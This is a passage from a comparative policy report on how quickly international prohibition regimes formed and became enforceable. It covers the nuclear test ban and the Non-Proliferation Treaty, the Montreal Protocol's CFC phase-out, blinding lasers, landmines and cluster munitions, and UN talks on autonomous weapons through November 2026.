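The negotiators worked from a draft that the United States and Britain had put forward in August 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 17 July 1963 the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in return for a clause allowing states to withdraw. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, and Harriman dropped the subject of nuclear proliferation. The envoys initialled the treaty on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.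 The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### Why ten days were enough

ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, attributes the short talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation. But the same deliberation preceded the failed negotiations on the wider treaty, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Leaving out underground tests mattered most, because they were the only tests that required foreign inspectors on Soviet soil to verify, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. Each side could monitor the other three environments with its own aircraft and instruments. The treaty therefore needed no inspectorate, no budget and no agreement on who would run the control posts, all of which had occupied the Geneva conference for years. It also bans peaceful explosions in those environments, so that nobody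 has to judge the purpose of a blast.

The small number of negotiators also helped speed up the test ban, which needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. An early Soviet draft named France as an original signatory, but Harriman persuaded Khrushchev to drop France, according to the Office of the Historian. France refused to join a few days after the envoys initialled the text. Its refusal did not delay the test ban, whereas an earlier French refusal had kept the 1922 Washington treaty on gas warfare from taking effect.

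### What the speed cost

Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, because the Senate would have rejected the treaty if they had opposed it. According to Kimball and Boese, he won their support by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. In August 1963, before the Senate voted, officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

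Underground testing went on for three more decades, and with the fallout gone, there was much less public pressure for a full ban. In 1991, other members of the 1963 treaty tried to amend it to cover underground tests, but amendments need the consent of all three original parties, and the United States refused. Governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

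France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific before stopping in 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the test ban took effect, and carried out another 22 atmospheric tests up to 1980. Both regarded the treaty as hypocritical because the superpowers had already run hundreds of tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive.

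Burr and Montford see the limited ban as a public health success and also as a sign of a deeper failure to stop testing altogether. However, it is hard to show that a full ban was achievable in July 1963, because Khrushchev had ruled out all inspections and the Senate would probably not have accepted a full ban without them. The near-agreement of 1960 may have been a better opportunity.

### Crisis, protest or strategy

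Accounts differ on how much the missile crisis, public protest and the superpowers' strategic interests contributed to the 1963 treaty. Western governments had offered limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, covering tests either in the atmosphere alone or in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. The main puzzle is why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had refused before.

Protest against nuclear testing explains why governments wanted an agreement, and why one that dealt only with fallout was worth signing. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later named public pressure as a main reason for the president's efforts. Protest doesn't explain why the treaty came in 1963, because it had been strong since the mid-1950s.

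Kimball and Boese cite both the missile crisis and the public outcry as reasons for the limited test ban, and Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about a test ban as the crisis ended. But Khrushchev responded to the crisis by offering inspections for a full ban, and he rejected a limited one out of hand until late spring 1963.

Khrushchev's quarrel with China had meanwhile reached a crisis, and Chinese and Soviet delegations were arguing in Moscow during the same weeks as the test ban talks. On 18 July Harriman cabled that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, so that China would be isolated by its refusal. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China to give up its bomb programme, and he told Harriman to explore whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against it. Khrushchev was unresponsive and claimed that China would be more restrained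 once it had nuclear weapons. He seems to have cared more about winning the argument within the communist movement than about preventing a Chinese bomb.

Most likely, protest made atmospheric tests politically damaging, the missile crisis made both leaders want an agreement, and the break with China made a limited one attractive to Khrushchev. The explanation about China is the least certain because it rests largely on American interpretations of his motives.

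### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed in the UN General Assembly in 1958 that countries with nuclear weapons should not pass them to others. The Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on this in 1961. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, sounded out allies and the Soviet Union in 1962, but Moscow objected to American plans for a nuclear fleet shared with NATO allies, including West Germany.

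After China's first test, the United States submitted a draft treaty to the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the UN General Assembly in September. The shared fleet remained the main obstacle until the United States abandoned it, and in late 1966 the two governments agreed on wording about the transfer of weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee, with the article on inspections left blank. They filled it in the following January, and states began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, once the three states that had negotiated the test ban and forty others had ratified it.

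The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, and commits them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts and visit the plants.

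Each country needed its own safeguards agreement, and these came slowly. The treaty gave its first members about two years, until early 1972, to conclude theirs. The IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement only in 1971, and the agreement for West Germany and its non-nuclear neighbours in the European Community took effect in 1977. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not sign an agreement until January 1992. It soon refused inspectors entry and announced that it would withdraw. The UN Security Council asked it to reconsider in May 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

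Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty at first checked almost entirely what governments declared, so they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Still, Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. American and Soviet protection of their allies probably explains part of the difference.

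### The five dates

| Date | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 1954: Nehru calls for a halt to testing | 1958: Ireland's proposal at the UN |
| Trigger | October 1962: the Cuban missile crisis | 1965: American and Soviet drafts, after China's first test |
| First binding text | August 1963 | July 1968 |
| Entry into force | October 1963 | March 1970 |
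| Working enforcement | October 1963 for the three original parties; 1980 for all atmospheric testing | About 1977 for declared material in most industrial countries; not yet for states that hide weapons work or stay outside |

For the test ban, "working enforcement" means that each power could detect a forbidden test and respond by resuming its own tests, which is the treaty's only penalty.

By that standard, the test ban gives the first "yes" answers. The three original parties stopped atmospheric tests for good about nine and a half years after Nehru's appeal, which is within the ten-year limit, and less than a year after the missile crisis, which is within all three limits. If the trigger is instead the opening of the Geneva talks in October 1958, the two-year answer becomes "no" and the five-year answer stays "yes" with three weeks to spare. If France and China count among the states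 that matter most, enforcement took 26 years from the start and 18 from the trigger, and all six answers are "no".

Six of the answers for the Non-Proliferation Treaty are "no." Safeguards did not cover most industrial countries until about nineteen years after Ireland's proposal and twelve years after the superpowers' first drafts.

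## Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 2010

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts a group of industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a region high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The original text required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals by the late 1990s. Less than three years later, the protocol's members agreed to stop using them completely, and the last deadline, for developing countries, was 2010.

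### From spray cans to Montreal

General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the 1920s. They were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, explained in *Nature* in 1974 why this might be dangerous. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

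*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) tells the story from the side of DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked for two or three years to settle the science and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. In 1975, before regulators acted, Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other large brands followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out all but essential aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market.

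The campaign then stalled for several years. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. The Academy soon cut its estimate to 2–4%, the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

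In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted such a loss, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was causing it. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the ozone hole a political trigger, though not a scientific one, because a "hole" drew public attention that a declining trend never had. In 1986 American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and one campaigner warned that inaction would make the recent Soviet reactor explosion at Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump".

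That June two DuPont scientists tested what growing CFC production would do to the ozone layer and found significant losses in almost every scenario. In September the company announced its support for international limits. A late draft of the protocol from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, still left open whether countries would have eight or ten years to halve production. The negotiators settled on a deadline of July 1998, nine and a half years after the treaty was due to take effect, and adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

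The protocol could enter into force once eleven ratifiers accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. This avoided the mistake of the 1912 opium convention, which any signatory could hold up, while still requiring most of the large users to join before the ban could start. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

### How a cut by half became a ban

The original text, reprinted in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limits each country to a percentage of what it produced and consumed in 1986. Because that year had already passed, industrial countries could not raise their allowance by making more CFCs before the treaty took effect. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking individual refrigerators. Each government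 could decide which uses to cut first.

The adjustment rule did the most to speed up the phase-out. From 1990, expert panels had to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. After a review, the members could tighten the limits on any listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. Six months after the members received formal notice, the new limits bound all of them without ratification, including those that had voted against the change. By contrast, other members of the 1963 test ban could not extend it to underground tests because the United States refused its consent.

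Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. The members used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustments, which required a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, took effect in just over eight months, while the amendment, which covered additional chemicals, took more than two years.

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990 members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later exports to them as well. In 1991 they listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, as a step towards banning those imports too. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits. These rules removed most of the commercial advantage of refusing to join.

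Developing countries needed a different incentive, because industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs and had caused most of the damage. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person could delay its cuts by ten years. In London the industrial countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching, but they refused to make companies license their technology, which developing countries had wanted. The delay had a drawback, because a developing country's allowance was based on its average consumption in 1995–97. A country that used more in those years received a larger allowance, up to the 0.3 kg limit.

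### A worked schedule

Suppose an industrial country made 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 42,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. The protocol weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, which is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113. The country's weighted production is therefore 100,000 tonnes. If it imported 5,000 and exported 25,000, its baseline consumption is 80,000 weighted tonnes.

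The table gives the country's annual limit, in weighted tonnes, at the end of each year. The London figures come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The members tightened the schedule again in Copenhagen in November 1992, and those limits appear in the consolidated treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

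| Year | Original 1987 schedule | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 64,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1994 | 64,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1995 | 64,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 1996 | 64,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 64,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| 1998 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| 2000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

From 1994 to 2000, the country could have consumed 388,000 weighted tonnes under the original schedule, 196,000 under London's and 40,000 under Copenhagen's. Two votes therefore cut permitted consumption for those seven years by about 90%. The London schedule was looser at first because it dropped a 20% cut due in 1993 in exchange for much deeper cuts later. Members could still allow some production for uses they agreed were essential.

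The London schedule applied to developing countries with a ten-year delay. A country with a baseline of 10,000 tonnes had to cut to 5,000 by 2005, 1,500 by 2007 and zero by 2010.

### Why governments moved so fast

DuPont had a financial reason to want a ban. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, partly because the collapse of the aerosol market had left American producers with too many factories. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only large chemical companies had the skill to make them. But few customers would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments banning CFCs.

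DuPont gave a different explanation. In March 1988 an international scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that management had already made the important decision in 1986. DuPont endorsed limits a year before aircraft measurements over Antarctica linked the ozone loss to chlorine, which supports their view.

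However, profit cannot explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. Its scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but the company shelved them. INSEAD (2026) asks in a teaching case why DuPont didn't combine science, innovation and public-private cooperation in the early 1970s. DuPont also wanted a transition of twenty to thirty years. The substitutes were not always profitable. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

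The threat of American regulation also helped produce the treaty. After the discovery of the ozone hole, DuPont and the industry's lobby group expected strict domestic limits unless they acted first, and the EPA said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine building up. They had reason to prefer a treaty, which would be slower than an American law and would also bind DuPont's European competitors, who had gained from the American aerosol ban. The Europeans at first accepted only a limit that left room for growth. American policy probably also influenced the final deadline. President George Bush announced that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995, and in Copenhagen the treaty's members adopted the same date for all industrial countries.

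Scientific assessment explains the treaty's later tightening better than it explains the original treaty. When governments signed in Montreal, the cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain, and the strongest evidence came in the following months. The scientific panels then gave members an agreed basis for each new vote.

The industry's structure helped too, as there were fewer than half a dozen major producers to win over. Users were far more numerous, but CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so few users had a strong reason to resist. Methyl bromide shows the importance of substitutes. Members of the same treaty had much more trouble phasing out this pesticide, which growers found hard to replace. They exempted its use in quarantine treatment and allowed other "critical uses" to continue after the deadline. The same voting rules applied to both chemicals, so they alone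 cannot explain the speed of the CFC ban.

The evidence suggests that the ozone hole and the threat of American law determined when governments acted, and that substitutes and the small number of producers let them go from a cut to a ban within three years.

### CFC-11 after 2010

The protocol has no international inspectorate. Governments report their own production and trade, so the figures leave out any factory a government does not know about. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so, like fallout, they can reveal a violation.

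Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements of the air to find a violation. Natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, while old foam and refrigerators leak some back. As the old equipment ran out, the concentration should have fallen faster. Instead, its decline had slowed since 2013, as co-author Rigby explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*. The extra emissions came to about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who did not work on the paper, told the Associated Press (2018) that this was "rogue production".

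Global averages could not identify the source, but monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, helped locate it. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, which summarises the research, attributes about 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The region was also releasing more carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, which suggested that factories there were making the gas as well as using it. Press reports pointed to small foam manufacturers. Chinese authorities inspected the industry and closed illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

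Scientists published evidence of the violation only about six years after it began, but the violation ended within about a year of publication. EFCTC, a trade body for fluorocarbon producers, calculated that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. Salawitch thought continued production would threaten that recovery. The violation did little lasting damage mainly because it ended, which depended on China's willingness to police its own companies.

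Legal production may now be the larger problem. The protocol exempts CFCs and related chemicals that manufacturers use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected little to escape and this use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals now escape, compared with the 0.5% negotiators assumed. The study estimates this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Even so, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

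### Whether this is a prohibition regime

Nadelmann might not have counted the Montreal Protocol as a prohibition regime, because governments enforce it mainly through quotas and licences rather than criminal law. The protocol lets them transfer production allowances to one another. Almost nobody thought it was evil to own a refrigerator that used CFCs. Because of the exemptions, making a CFC can be legal or illegal depending on how the buyer uses it.

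This report's wider definition includes the protocol because it led governments to forbid private companies from making and selling these chemicals for most purposes. The protocol also fits Nadelmann's observation that global norms tend to copy the laws of dominant states, since the United States had restricted aerosols years earlier.

### The five dates

| Date | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|
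| Start of the campaign | 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper, which American campaigners soon took up |
| Trigger | May 1985: scientists report the ozone hole |
| First binding text | September 1987 for a cut by half; June 1990 for a full ban on CFCs |
| Entry into force | January 1989 for the protocol; March 1991 for the full ban |
| Working enforcement | 1996 for CFCs in most industrial countries; 2010 for developing countries, with a lapse in eastern China until about 2019 |

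As with the slave trade and opium, the early campaigners mainly targeted their own country's industry, so 1974 is an early date for the start of an international campaign.

Counting to 1996, the ban took twenty-two years from the start and ten years and seven months from the trigger, so all six answers are "no", the last by only a few months. If the trigger is instead DuPont's change of position in September 1986, the ban was working within ten years. Counting to 2010, the ban took thirty-six years from the start and almost twenty-five from the original trigger.

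Industrial countries had to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, just over four years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The freeze came within five years, but it does not pass the five-year test because it was a limit, not a ban. Companies could still make almost as much as before.

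## Landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Any single member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike, can block a new rule. By contrast, two-thirds of the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits for everyone. The convention's members banned blinding lasers in 1995. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions gave up on reaching agreement there and wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. The convention's members have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, since 2014 but have produced no treaty.

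### How the consensus rule works

The convention itself contains few restrictions. The rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols, and each state chooses which to accept. The first three, from 1980, covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons.

Adding a protocol takes at least three decisions. The members give a group of experts a mandate, the experts agree on a text, and a conference of the members adopts it. Each decision needs consensus, which means that no member formally objects. An adopted protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it.

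Suppose 127 of the 128 members want to negotiate a ban and one does not. That member can refuse the mandate, or accept it and later object to a sentence in the experts' report or to the agenda of the meeting that would discuss the report. It seldom has to do either, because the other members usually soften the text until nobody objects.

A government can have reason to block a protocol it could simply decline to join, because a ban also affects states outside it by making the weapon disreputable and discouraging their allies from buying or storing it. Long talks also help such a government, which can tell critics that diplomats are dealing with the matter. The rule's defenders reply that it keeps the armies that own the weapons in the talks, and that these armies would ignore limits adopted against their wishes.

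### Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1998

Sweden and Switzerland raised the use of lasers against soldiers' eyes at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The Red Cross then held several expert meetings, but most governments saw no urgency. By 1995 the weapons were close to deployment. The American armed forces were developing several laser systems, including one mounted on a rifle, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser for sale. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes that spring.

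On 1 September 1995 the US Defense Secretary, William Perry, announced that American forces would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The convention's first Review Conference opened in Vienna later that month and adopted a protocol on 13 October, six weeks after the announcement. The protocol took effect in July 1998.

The protocol forbids members to use laser weapons designed to blind the naked eye permanently, or to transfer them to anyone, but it does not forbid making or storing them. If a laser used to measure the distance to a tank happens to blind a crewman, that does not break the rule. As with chemical weapons, the definition depends on the purpose of the device, so armies could keep the lasers they relied on for aiming and for guiding bombs.

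This narrowness largely explains why the major powers agreed. They gave up very little, since an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually also shoot him. They also feared that a weaker enemy with cheap portable lasers could endanger their pilots, and the United States depended on its air force more than any other country did. No army's plans yet depended on the weapon, and there were no large stocks to destroy or factories to close. Blinding also horrified people, and military lawyers found that objection hard to answer.

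The United States, whose change of policy had made the protocol possible, did not accept it until January 2009. The protocol has no inspectors or penalties. Press reports in 2003 claimed that North Korea, which is not a party to the convention, had aimed a Chinese-made blinding laser at American helicopters. There is little other evidence that armies have used such weapons, although it is hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the weapon's limited value.

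### Leaving the forum to ban landmines, 1992 to 1999

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches its tripwire, and it can stay active for decades. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. In 1993, France asked for a conference to review the convention's rules on mines.

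The Review Conference that banned blinding lasers needed two more sessions to agree on a revised mines protocol, which it adopted in May 1996. The protocol still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines that metal detectors could find, but mines used outside fenced and guarded areas had to self-destruct. At most one in ten of those could still be live after 30 days, and one in a thousand after 120 days. States could delay complying with the main technical rules for up to nine years.

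Canada then held a conference in Ottawa for governments that favoured a ban. As it closed on 5 October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked the fifty governments there to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not cleared the deadline with most of them, and some diplomats were annoyed. Austria supplied a draft, and governments worked on it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels.

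This route differed from the convention's in two main respects. Only governments that had declared support for a complete ban could take part fully in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. Those governments could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus, so no government had a veto.

The United States had tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus and never began negotiations on it. American diplomats came to Oslo late and asked for an exception for Korea, where mines helped defend the border, another for mines packaged with anti-tank weapons, and a long transition period. If Oslo had also required consensus, the other delegations would have had to accept these demands or go home without a treaty. They refused, and President Clinton announced on 17 September that the United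 States would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty the next day.

In Ottawa, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation. It took effect on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification. The treaty bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and gives each member four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields. Members can ask for more time to clear mines.

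### How campaigners changed governments' minds about mines

Price, the political scientist who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, also wrote about the landmine campaign in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Nearly every army used landmines, and few people had thought of them as a special problem. Price argues that governments gave up landmines because campaigners taught them to see the weapon differently.

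Campaigners against landmines first collected evidence from surgeons and mine-clearers about who was being hurt, which defence ministries had never gathered. They then built a network across many countries, with allies inside governments. They linked the norm against mines to older ones, mainly the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and the revulsion against poison gas. Finally, they shifted the burden of proof by demanding that governments justify their mines in public, and many officials found that they had no good explanation. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired officer, helped their case by concluding that mines had rarely been decisive.

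Price's account explains why countries such as Canada and Belgium changed their minds without being threatened. It explains less well why the United States and Russia kept their mines after hearing the same evidence. Persuasion seems to have worked best where the armed forces had little to lose. Timing also helped. The Cold War had ended, and Princess Diana, who had walked through a minefield in Angola that January, died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

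### Cluster munitions, 2003 to 2010

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some of these do not explode on landing and then act much like mines. Campaigners formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003. That same month, the convention's members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict the weapons themselves.

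In the summer of 2006 Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of the war. UN officials estimated that they left up to a million unexploded bomblets. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held its third Review Conference that November. Some governments asked for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, but the larger military powers would accept only further discussion. Norway announced at the end of the meeting that it would start its own process.

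Norway copied the Ottawa method to ban cluster munitions. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 governments adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. During the conference, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, overrode military objections and gave up the last types Britain had wanted to keep. In December, 94 governments signed the treaty, and it took effect on 1 August 2010.

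The negotiators made concessions to keep the support of America's allies. The definition leaves out some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, provided each bomblet seeks out a single target and can disable itself. Members may also fight alongside a non-member that uses cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO countries.

The consensus rule then worked against the powers that had benefited from it. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol to the 1980 convention that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments objected that it would legitimise the newer ones, and the proposal failed.

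### What the two treaties achieved

The main evidence comes from the *Landmine Monitor* and the *Cluster Munition Monitor*, yearly reports by researchers linked to the two campaigns. These researchers have an interest in the treaties' success, but governments and the UN use their figures, and no other count is as complete.

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than fifty countries once made them, and the *Landmine Monitor* now lists about a dozen as producers, though some may no longer be making them. Legal trade has nearly stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,500 in 2013, and the true fall was probably larger because the early counts missed more victims. Recorded casualties then rose to more than 5,700 in 2023, amid wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

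By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all 1.49 million of their declared weapons, which contained 179 million bomblets, as the treaty required. But the treaty did less to protect civilians. The *Cluster Munition Monitor* recorded 1,172 casualties in 2022, the highest number since it began reporting in 2010, and most were in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the treaty, and the United States, also a non-member, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

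The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. The *Landmine Monitor* estimates that Russia holds about 26.5 million anti-personnel mines, nearly half as many as all the members have destroyed. For some years the landmine norm seemed to restrain even non-members, as few governments laid new mines and the United States had almost stopped using them. But the norm did not stop Russia, a non-member with a large army, from using mines when it decided it needed them in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

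In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, and Ukraine declared that it was suspending it. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty in March.

### Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, an autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks a target based on what its sensors detect, and the operator may not know what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a coalition of organisations launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign in April 2013.

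Governments took up the subject quickly. In 2013 the convention's members told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, and the experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. By 2024, ten years of talks had produced no rule. Human Rights Watch (2024) blamed the consensus requirement and accused a few military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, of exploiting it.

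In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. That November the convention's members responded by agreeing to three more years of work. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* points out that the group would meet for ten days a year and adopt its report by consensus. That made thirty days of meetings before the deadline, only about twice as long as the Oslo conference took to finish the landmine treaty.

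Supporters of a treaty meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, which adopts resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block them, though they are not binding. Austria led the effort in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report |
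| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Set up further consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Asked the expert group to finish its text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| October 2026 | 163 | Not given | Not given | Called for negotiations on an instrument |

The full Assembly confirmed the 2024 result by 166 votes to 3 in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the 2025 result by 164 to 6. The few states that withheld support include some important ones. In the 2023 vote, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained, according to a United Nations press release.

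The United States supported the 2023 resolution, but its position has since hardened. In 2025 it voted against a separate resolution on military AI that it had backed the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology. That argument would apply at least as strongly to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

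The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report. The text set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The agreement was progress, because governments had disagreed for years about what the talks were about.

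Support for negotiations had also grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 members of the convention. Before the Seventh Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch called in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

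### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. the next day. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Even Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying The Guardian.

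The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Russia did the most to slow the meeting down. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, and delegates never carried out the convention review for which the conference was named. Diplomats spent much of the last night negotiating a handful of words.

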